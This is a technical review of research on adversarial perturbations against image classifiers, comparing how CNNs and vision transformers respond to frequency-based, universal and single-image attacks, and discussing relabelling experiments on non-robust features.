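Waves are special for a convolution because it applies the same filter at every position. Take a single row of pixels and the filter (1, −2, 1), which compares each pixel with its two neighbours. For the wave cos(θx), the output is

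cos(θ(x − 1)) − 2cos(θx) + cos(θ(x + 1)) = −2(1 − cos θ) · cos(θx)

This is the same wave multiplied by a number, which is 0 for a constant row (θ = 0) and −4 for a row that alternates from pixel to pixel (θ = π). Other filters give other numbers, but always one for each frequency. A second layer multiplies the wave again. If each layer multiplies one wave by 1.5 and leaves another unchanged, the first is about 58 times as strong as the second after ten layers.

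Tsuzuku and Sato, in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, prove the general version for networks whose layers have no nonlinear steps, do not shrink the image, and use filters that wrap around its edges. The directions that such a network amplifies most can always be chosen to be single waves, each with its own mix of colours. Normalisation and skip connections do not change this result. If a layer moves its filter s pixels at a time, the directions become combinations of waves whose frequencies differ by multiples of N/s, where N is the width of the image.

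The last result also applies to a ViT's first layer, which is a convolution that moves 16 pixels at a time. For an image 224 pixels wide, the frequencies differ by multiples of 14. Every patch passes through the same matrix, so one of the layer's most sensitive directions is a single 16-by-16 patch repeated 196 times. This is consistent with the patch grids in perturbations made for ViTs. The result does not extend to later layers, because attention combines patches with weights that depend on the image.

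Real CNNs have nonlinear layers, so Tsuzuku and Sato tested the prediction. They added one wave at a time to images, recorded the fooling rate for each frequency, and picked the frequency with the highest average rate across four ImageNet CNNs. The table gives the fooling rates at an L-infinity budget of 10. The "signed wave" keeps only the sign of the wave and changes every pixel by the maximum amount allowed. For the last row, Tsuzuku and Sato took the best of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' published patterns for each network.

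| Pattern | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 8.2% | 8.5% | 11.5% | 9.5% |
| One wave | 34.6% | 38.7% | 49.7% | 36.8% |
| The same wave, signed | 44.1% | 40.1% | 53.3% | 39.5% |
| Best published UAP | 45.5% | 49.7% | 64.8% | 56.0% |

On average, the signed wave fooled the CNNs on 44% of photographs, compared with 54% for the UAPs and 9% for noise. A wave described by two whole numbers achieved nearly four fifths of the UAPs' advantage over noise. The comparison somewhat favours the wave, because Tsuzuku and Sato chose its frequency by testing these four networks on photographs, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the UAPs on other networks.

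The networks' architecture contributes to this sensitivity. A fully connected network trained on the same small images mostly lacked the CNNs' sharp sensitivity to particular frequencies. The training data also matter. On CIFAR-10, one wave with a budget of 10 fooled four CNNs on 51% to 82% of images. On MNIST digits, three of the four kinds of CNN changed fewer than 1% of their labels even at a budget of 30. Convolution may explain why the sensitive directions are waves, while the data and training help determine which waves matter and how much.

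### Which frequencies affect ViTs

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, compared CNNs and ViTs by blurring attacked images. They computed a separate perturbation for each image on the network under attack, with an L-infinity limit of 8. They then removed all frequencies above a cutoff, raised the cutoff step by step, and measured accuracy on the attacked images and on equally blurred originals.

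When a low-pass filter left only low frequencies, four CNNs on CIFAR-10 had almost the same accuracy on attacked and original images. As the cutoff rose, accuracy on the attacked images climbed to about 40%, because more of the image was available, and then fell to zero as the harmful middle and high frequencies returned. For a ViT, a Swin and a DeiT, accuracy on attacked and original images already differed by 10 to 20 percentage points at low frequencies. Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks on CNNs work through middle and high frequencies, and attacks on transformers through low and middle ones.

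An earlier result on ImageNet is consistent with this. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that defences that mainly remove high frequencies from an image do not help plain ViTs, although they help hybrids with local layers. If the harmful part of a perturbation lies at lower frequencies, removing the higher ones leaves it in place.

The evidence on CNNs is less consistent. Tsuzuku and Sato found their ImageNet CNNs most sensitive to mid-frequency waves and fairly resistant to high-frequency ones. But the two studies addressed different questions. A perturbation made for one image can exploit fine detail at exact positions in that image, while a fixed wave has to work on many photographs with different details. Fixed directions for CNNs may therefore have lower frequencies than single-image perturbations, closer to the range that affects ViTs.

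Image size may also affect Chen and colleagues' comparison. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, and a standard ViT-B/16 takes images 224 pixels wide. If they enlarged the images for the transformers but not for the CNNs, the same cutoff would remove different details for the two families.

*Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers* (Zhou, Shi and Wang, 2024) describes an attack that changes low frequencies within each patch. The attack repeatedly queries the target and uses only the label it returns. It divides the image into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, writes each block as a sum of 256 waves for each colour, and changes only the nine with the lowest frequencies. It makes larger changes to blocks with more contrast. The table shows the share of 100 photographs for which this attack and the same kind of search over all pixel values each found a perturbation with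 an L2 length below 5.

| Target | Search over all pixel values | Low frequencies in each block |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT, tiny | 68% | 84% |
| DeiT, small | 45% | 72% |
| DeiT, base | 46% | 60% |
| Swin, tiny | 53% | 70% |
| Swin, small | 34% | 34% |
| Swin, base | 31% | 50% |
| ResNet-50 | 67% | 58% |
| VGG-16 | 82% | 75% |

The restriction helped against five of the six transformers and hurt against both CNNs. Searching over fewer numbers could be easier against any network, so this contrast is better evidence of a difference between the families than the transformers' improvement alone. Part of the improvement comes from the emphasis on high-contrast blocks. Without it, the success rates on the three DeiT models were 81%, 63% and 60%, still well above the ordinary search. On the Swin models they were 52%, 33% and 46%, and only the largest Swin still showed a clear gain. Blocks of 16 pixels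 may suit Swin less because it divides the image into smaller patches, usually 4 pixels wide.

Block size mattered for the tiny DeiT, whose patches are 16 pixels wide. The median perturbation was 2.5 long with blocks of 16 pixels, 3.1 with blocks of 8 and 3.8 with blocks of 20. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) found a similar effect with a different attack, which replaces one small square of the image. The attack fooled a small DeiT on 61.5% of images when the square matched one of the network's patches, and on 47.9% when the square was placed at random.

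These attacks all adapt to the image or query the target, so they do not show that a fixed low-frequency pattern fools ViTs. "Low frequency" can also refer either to each block of a pattern or to the whole image. A block of a single shade has the lowest possible frequency, but a mosaic of such blocks has sharp edges at every border, which add high frequencies to the whole image. Chen and colleagues' filter would remove those edges, while Zhou and colleagues' attack can create them.

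A fairer control for ViTs would test each drawn pattern at several tile sizes, including one that repeats exactly with the patches, because a pattern may fail only because its tiles are the wrong size. Zhang and colleagues' tiles of circles were about 50 pixels wide, which does not match a grid of 16-pixel patches. The best tile size also varied among CNNs. Against three adversarially trained CNNs, a grid of four large tiles worked best, and rhombuses in a grid of 49 succeeded on only 7% of photographs.

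### Noise with the same size and spectrum

Drawn patterns show whether an attacker needs a dataset, but they differ from a dataset-derived direction in many ways. A more exact control is random noise that matches the direction's size and its strength at each frequency. It tests whether the particular direction matters or only its mixture of coarse and fine detail.

Ordinary noise is a poor control because its strength is spread evenly over all frequencies, most of which are high. If a network responds only to the lowest quarter of the frequencies horizontally and vertically, those frequencies contain a sixteenth of the noise's squared length, so only a quarter of its length has any effect. A smooth pattern of the same length can lie entirely within those frequencies, so it would appear far more harmful than noise even if its exact shape did not matter.

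To make matched noise, an experimenter takes the Fourier transform of the perturbation, which represents each colour as a sum of waves:

F(u, v) = |F(u, v)| · e^(iφ(u, v))

The amplitude |F| is the strength of a wave, and the phase φ fixes the position of its crests. The experimenter keeps every amplitude, adds a random angle to every phase and transforms back. The experimenter uses the same angles for all three colours, to preserve the colour mix at each frequency, and opposite angles for opposite frequencies, to keep the pixel values real. The result has the same L2 length and spectrum as the original, but the waves no longer line up to form its edges and shapes.

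An L-infinity budget is harder to match. A pattern that changes every value by exactly 10 turns into noise with a typical change of 10 but a largest change of nearly 50. Scaling the noise down to fit the budget would leave about a fifth of its length, while clipping it would leave about 72% and alter the spectrum. A practical compromise is to alternate between restoring the original spectrum and restoring the original set of pixel changes until both nearly match.

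For a single wave, the new phase only shifts the bands, so the matched noise should fool a CNN about as often as the wave does. This result would correctly show that only the wave's frequency matters. For a class-mean difference or a pooled gradient, the experimenter would generate many samples of matched noise and test them on the same photographs, for a CNN and a ViT separately. If the direction fools both families more often than the matched noise does, they share a sensitivity to something more specific than a range of frequencies. If it does so only for the CNN, any success on the ViT may come from the spectrum alone. The noise takes its spectrum from the perturbation, and so perhaps from the dataset, so this control complements drawn patterns but cannot replace them.

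The existing noise controls match the tested pattern only in size, if at all. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues matched the L2 length of their noise to that of the UAP. Tsuzuku and Sato matched only the largest allowed change, and noise drawn uniformly within that limit has a smaller L2 length than a wave with the same limit. This difference does not explain their result, because their noise with a limit of 20 was longer than the wave with a limit of 10 but fooled the CNNs on only 15% to 20% of photographs. Zhang, Benz and colleagues' uniform noise and Zhang and colleagues' pixel-by-pixel noise also have a flat spectrum.

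The closest thing to a spectrum-matched control is a random vector that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew from the space spanned by 100 singular vectors. Its spectrum is probably similar to that of their UAP. On CaffeNet, its advantage over ordinary noise was little more than a third of the UAP's, so most of the UAP's advantage seems to depend on its exact direction, at least for this one CNN. The vector also retains more information about the directions the network is sensitive to than its spectrum alone does. Noise matched only in spectrum might therefore do worse, which would mean that even more of the effect depends on direction.

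## Experiments that alter the training data

An experimenter has to change a network's training images to find out whether its sensitivities came from them, because drawn patterns cannot show this. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) built training sets in which most images had the wrong label and the only evidence for that label was a faint perturbation. Networks trained on these sets still learned to classify ordinary images, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary images.

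### Useful features that a small step reverses

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Each image has a label y of +1 or −1, and a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive even when an attacker changes every image, within the allowed limit, to make y·f(x) as low as possible. A non-robust feature is useful, but the attacker can push its average below zero.

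The two-coordinate example from the theory section has one robust and one non-robust feature at an attack budget of 0.25. The average of y·f(x) is 0.71 for the first coordinate and 0.89 for the second, so the second is more useful. The attack lowers these averages to 0.53 and −0.22, so the second coordinate is non-robust. Ordinary training favours features that predict the label, so a network trained this way will rely heavily on the second coordinate.

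A simple explanation of transfer is that two networks trained on similar images learn some of the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses such a feature causes both to misclassify the image.

### Training on wrongly labelled images

The experiment starts with an ordinary ResNet-50. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues choose a target class, either at random or by taking the next class in a fixed order, in which case the target for every bird is "cat". They change the image in 100 small gradient steps until the ResNet-50 assigns it to the target class, and then relabel it as that class. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the total change has an L2 norm of at most 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, which has nine groups of animals. A changed picture of a bird still looks like a bird to a person, so its new label appears wrong.

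They then train a new network from scratch on the relabelled images and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to judge because 118 of the 203 original classes in that dataset are dogs. Unless the test set was balanced, a network that always predicted "dog" would score about 58%.

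The next-class version is the stricter test. Every training image of a bird is labeled "cat", so a network that relied on the visible bird would learn to call birds cats and get nearly every test image wrong. The new CIFAR-10 network gave the true label for 43.7% of test images and the next class for 16.2%, so it had relied more on the perturbations than on what a person would see.

When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations on an adversarially trained network, the result reversed. The network then trained on the perturbed images gave the true label for 5.8% of test images and the next class for 65.5%. Adversarial training discourages a network from using non-robust features, so perturbations made on such a network contain few of them. This control shows that relabelling alone doesn't explain the earlier result, which depends on the network used to make the perturbations.

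In the random-class version, a small perturbation cannot reverse a robust feature, but it can move it slightly towards the target class, and a new network might learn from many such shifts. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that this leakage could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an accuracy of 88%. The experiment with the adversarially trained network also suggests some leakage, since its random-class images produced an accuracy of 25.2% on CIFAR-10. Leakage is a less likely explanation for the next-class result, because there the robust features strongly favour the wrong class.

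### Five convolutional architectures

Ilyas and colleagues then compared five architectures. For each one, they trained a network on the next-class images made with the ResNet-50 and measured its accuracy on ordinary images. They also trained a network of the same architecture on the original data and measured how often the ResNet-50's perturbations fooled it. The architectures that learned more from the perturbed images were easier to fool. This also held when they counted only attacks that produced the chosen label.

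We would expect this if the architectures share non-robust features. If an architecture readily learns the patterns in the ResNet-50's perturbations, it probably also learned them from ordinary photographs, and it will respond when an attacker adds them.

All five architectures were convolutional, since the first ViTs appeared a year later. With one source and five points, the plot also does not rule out that an architecture built much like a ResNet-50 may do well on both measures because it processes images in a similar way. In that case, the shared patterns would come partly from the family of networks as well as from the data.

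### Perturbations that contain no such features

Other perturbations fool one network and teach another almost nothing. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), the attacker tries to fool one ResNet-18, f, without fooling ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, trained from different random starts. For an image x with true label y and target class t, the attack lowers

L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y)

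where L is the loss for the stated label. The first term pushes f towards the target class, and the second keeps the other ten networks correct. Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment on CIFAR-10. The table gives the results at an L2 budget of 2.5.

| Measure | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked network gives the target class | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Newly trained ResNet-18 gives the target class | 82.5% | 1.7% |
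| Network trained on the perturbed images gives the true label | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| The same network gives the next class | 27.3% | 70.8% |

Both attacks almost always fool the network they target. But Nakkiran's perturbations hardly transfer, even to another ResNet-18, and a network trained on images containing them learns to associate the visible content with the wrong labels. The ordinary attack also gave weaker results than in the original experiment. At an L-infinity budget of 8, the network trained on that attack's images classified only 23.7% of test images correctly and assigned 40.4% to the next class.

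Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never attributed all adversarial perturbations to useful features. They added that Nakkiran's result fits the trend in their plot, because a new network learns very little from perturbations that barely transfer.

Both sides can be right if an ordinary perturbation mixes patterns from the data with quirks of the source network. Failed transfer from a ResNet to a ViT may then mean only that the attack relied mostly on quirks. This could explain why, in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, plain gradient steps on a ResNet-50 hardly affected a ViT while the OPS attack usually fooled it. OPS combines gradients from many altered copies, which probably removes some of the quirks.

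Nakkiran also built a task in which the classes differ only in a robust way. The images are all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. Pixel values are near −1 or 1, so a linear classifier can remain correct when every pixel changes by 0.9. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 such images was robust after one pass through the data. Once it had fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, changing pixels by 0.01 was enough to flip its prediction on almost every test image. Moving from one class to the other along the difference between their means takes a step about 100 times as large, so that difference does not explain the vulnerability.

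### Other ways of training, and the missing test on ViTs

A network can learn to classify images by a meaningless mark planted in them, so usefulness for classification may be too low a standard for counting something as a real feature. For this reason, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether non-robust features also help networks that learn without labels.

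They used a second kind of dataset from Ilyas and colleagues. To make each example, Ilyas and colleagues took a randomly chosen image, changed it slightly until a trained network's last layer of features responded as it would to a different image, and gave it that different image's label. A supervised network that Ilyas and colleagues had trained on such images reached 87.7% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

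Li and colleagues compared supervised training with three self-supervised methods. Contrastive learning trains a network to give altered copies of an image similar vectors, a masked autoencoder learns to fill in hidden patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise. The team added a linear classifier to each self-supervised network, measured its accuracy on ordinary images, and divided that by the method's accuracy when trained on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.31 for non-robust features and 0.79 for robust ones.

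The masked autoencoder, a small ViT, did poorly, but this is weak evidence about transformers because the contrastive network, a ResNet-18, also did poorly. The training method can therefore cause the failure without a change of architecture.

In a further test, Li and colleagues used the self-supervised networks themselves to generate the non-robust features. These CIFAR-10 results are the closest available to a relabelling experiment across convolutional and transformer classifiers. The table gives accuracy on ordinary images, where random guessing would score 10%.

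| Source of the features | Supervised ResNet-18 learns | Contrastive ResNet-18 learns | Masked ViT learns | Diffusion network learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive ResNet-18 | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked ViT | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion network | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

A ViT learned nothing from the contrastive ResNet's features, but a supervised ResNet of the same design also learned little from them. The contrastive ResNet learned almost as much from the ViT's features as the ViT did. The accuracies are too low, and the training methods too different, to show an effect of architecture.

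Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method. They also found that perturbations transferred well among three supervised CNNs but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture stayed the same. The separation between training methods was less sharp when the attacks used a simplified version of the contrastive loss. Those attacks lowered classification accuracy from 78.5% to 33.2%, while attacks that increased the original contrastive loss lowered it only to 70.3%.

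The phrase "not real features" overstates the result. A network can fill in a hidden patch mainly from the visible content around it, so learning a faint pattern that predicts a label would help it little. Its failure to learn the pattern shows that the training task affects what a network learns, but the pattern can still be present in the images. Perturbations can also transfer between training methods when they are allowed to be larger. Xu and colleagues computed a pattern on a CLIP model trained with captions, and it made both supervised CNNs and supervised transformers give a chosen label, although it was eight times as strong as the perturbations in this comparison.

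A brief search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no version of the relabelling experiment that used a supervised ViT to generate the perturbations or trained one on them. The claim that CNNs and ViTs learn the same non-robust features is therefore an extrapolation from results on CNNs.

To test this, an experimenter could make one set of relabelled images with a ResNet and another with a ViT, then train a new network of each kind on each set. The new ViTs would have to start from random weights, because a pretrained one might already be able to recognise the true classes. ViTs trained from scratch on small datasets have low accuracy, so each network's result should be measured as a share of its accuracy when trained on the original data. If the trend among the five CNNs extends to ViTs, a ViT should learn little from a ResNet's plain perturbations, which rarely transfer to it, and more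 from perturbations made with a stronger attack.

### Why networks can learn from perturbations at all

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that this kind of learning works in a simple case. Their network has one hidden layer and separates two classes, and its N training images are almost perpendicular to one another. After long training, it labels a new image z by the sign of

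Σ λₙyₙ(xₙ·z)

where xₙ and yₙ are the training images and labels, and the λₙ are positive weights. The best perturbation towards a target class t, which is +1 or −1, is therefore a step along t·w, where w = Σ λₙyₙxₙ. This line is the same for every image. If the weights are equal and the classes have the same size, w points along the difference between the class means.

Now perturb each image by a length ε towards a random target tₙ, relabel it, and train a second network. Let u be the direction w scaled to length 1, and take equal weights for simplicity. The second network then classifies along

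Σ tₙ(xₙ + ε·tₙ·u) = Σ tₙxₙ + N·ε·u

because tₙ² = 1. The first sum comes from the visible images. Since their new labels are random, their effects on a typical test image largely cancel. The perturbations all contribute in the same direction, so with enough images the second network makes nearly the same decisions as the first. The exceptions are test images that closely resemble a few training images and have little in common with the rest.

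Kumano and colleagues also analyse perturbations added to random noise instead of photographs. The second network, trained only on this perturbed noise, can again learn to classify natural images.

Photographs do not satisfy the theorem's assumption, which for 50,000 images of equal norm requires the cosine between any two to be below 1/150,000. The theorem also does not cover convolution or attention. Where it does apply, all images pushed towards the same class receive the same perturbation, so a universal perturbation should teach a new network as much as single-image perturbations do.

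### The signal in universal perturbations

Networks learn much less from universal perturbations computed on trained CNNs than from perturbations computed for single images. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, repeated the random-class experiment with ResNet-18 networks and ten broad groups of ImageNet classes. They made one dataset by perturbing each image separately and another by using universal patterns, computed to push many images towards the same class. In the second dataset they kept only the images on which a universal pattern succeeded, and they reduced the first to match. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on ordinary images; guessing would again give 10%.

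| Images and budget | Single-image perturbations | Universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet groups, L2 length of 6 | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| ImageNet groups, L-infinity change of 8 | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 length of 1 | 64.3% | 23.3% |

Leakage from robust features may explain some of the remaining signal, but not all of it. Universal perturbations still produced 19.1% accuracy in a next-class version at the L-infinity budget.

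Park and colleagues also varied the number of images that had to share one perturbation, using a single training setting throughout.

| Images sharing a perturbation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

Dividing the perturbation budget between images does not seem to explain why training on shared perturbations gives lower accuracy. Single-image perturbations of half the length gave an accuracy of 76.6%, well above the 57.1% for full-length perturbations shared by pairs of images.

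Memorisation is another possible explanation. When the same pattern appears on many images with the same label, a new network can memorise it and learn nothing about the class. Park and colleagues found that using more distinct universal patterns raised accuracy only marginally, although patterns for the same class tend to look alike. The drop at 16 images is harder to explain by memorisation, since a dataset made this way contains many different patterns.

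The universal patterns look more meaningful to people than single-image perturbations. When magnified, they show pieces such as a bird's head or the outline of a car, and the most recognisable pieces are also the most effective on their own. The patterns keep part of their effect when shifted across the image, whereas single-image perturbations lose theirs when shifted by more than eight pixels. Park and colleagues' explanation for this assumes that the network responds similarly to shifted images, which convolution makes likely but a ViT has to learn.

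Two patterns computed for the same class from different starting points contain similar pieces in different places, so their cosine similarity can be near zero.

The signal also weakened when the architecture changed. Park and colleagues took networks trained on ordinary images, froze all but the last layer, and trained that layer on images with universal perturbations. Accuracy on ordinary images was 36.9% with an ordinary ResNet-18, 35.0% with one trained from a different random start, and 26.4% with a VGG-16. An adversarially trained network reached 22.3%. So even switching between two CNNs removed much of the accuracy that universal perturbations provided beyond robust features. Universal perturbations also transferred less often than single-image ones to another ResNet-18 and to a VGG-16.

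### Shared features without a shared direction

The relabelling experiments are good evidence that supervised CNNs of different designs learn some of the same non-robust features, but one fixed direction may not reverse those features in every image. For example, if two networks both use the product of two pixels, as in the altered 3s and 7s, whether increasing one pixel raises or lowers the product depends on the sign of the other. A small fixed pattern therefore raises the product in some images and lowers it in others.

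Features in photographs could depend on content in a similar way. For example, if a network responds to fine texture along an animal's outline, the attacker's perturbation has to follow that outline, which differs in every photograph. Averaging images or gradients would blur the outline.

Park and colleagues' results suggest that this dependence extends to the individual image. When they computed each universal perturbation on images from only one of the ten groups, the new network's accuracy rose from 23.2% to 23.9%. Restricting the images to a single original class, such as one breed of terrier, raised it to 27.1%, still far below the 74.5% for single-image perturbations. A CNN and a ViT could therefore share many non-robust features, and strong single-image attacks could transfer between them, even if class means and universal perturbations computed on one had little effect on the other.
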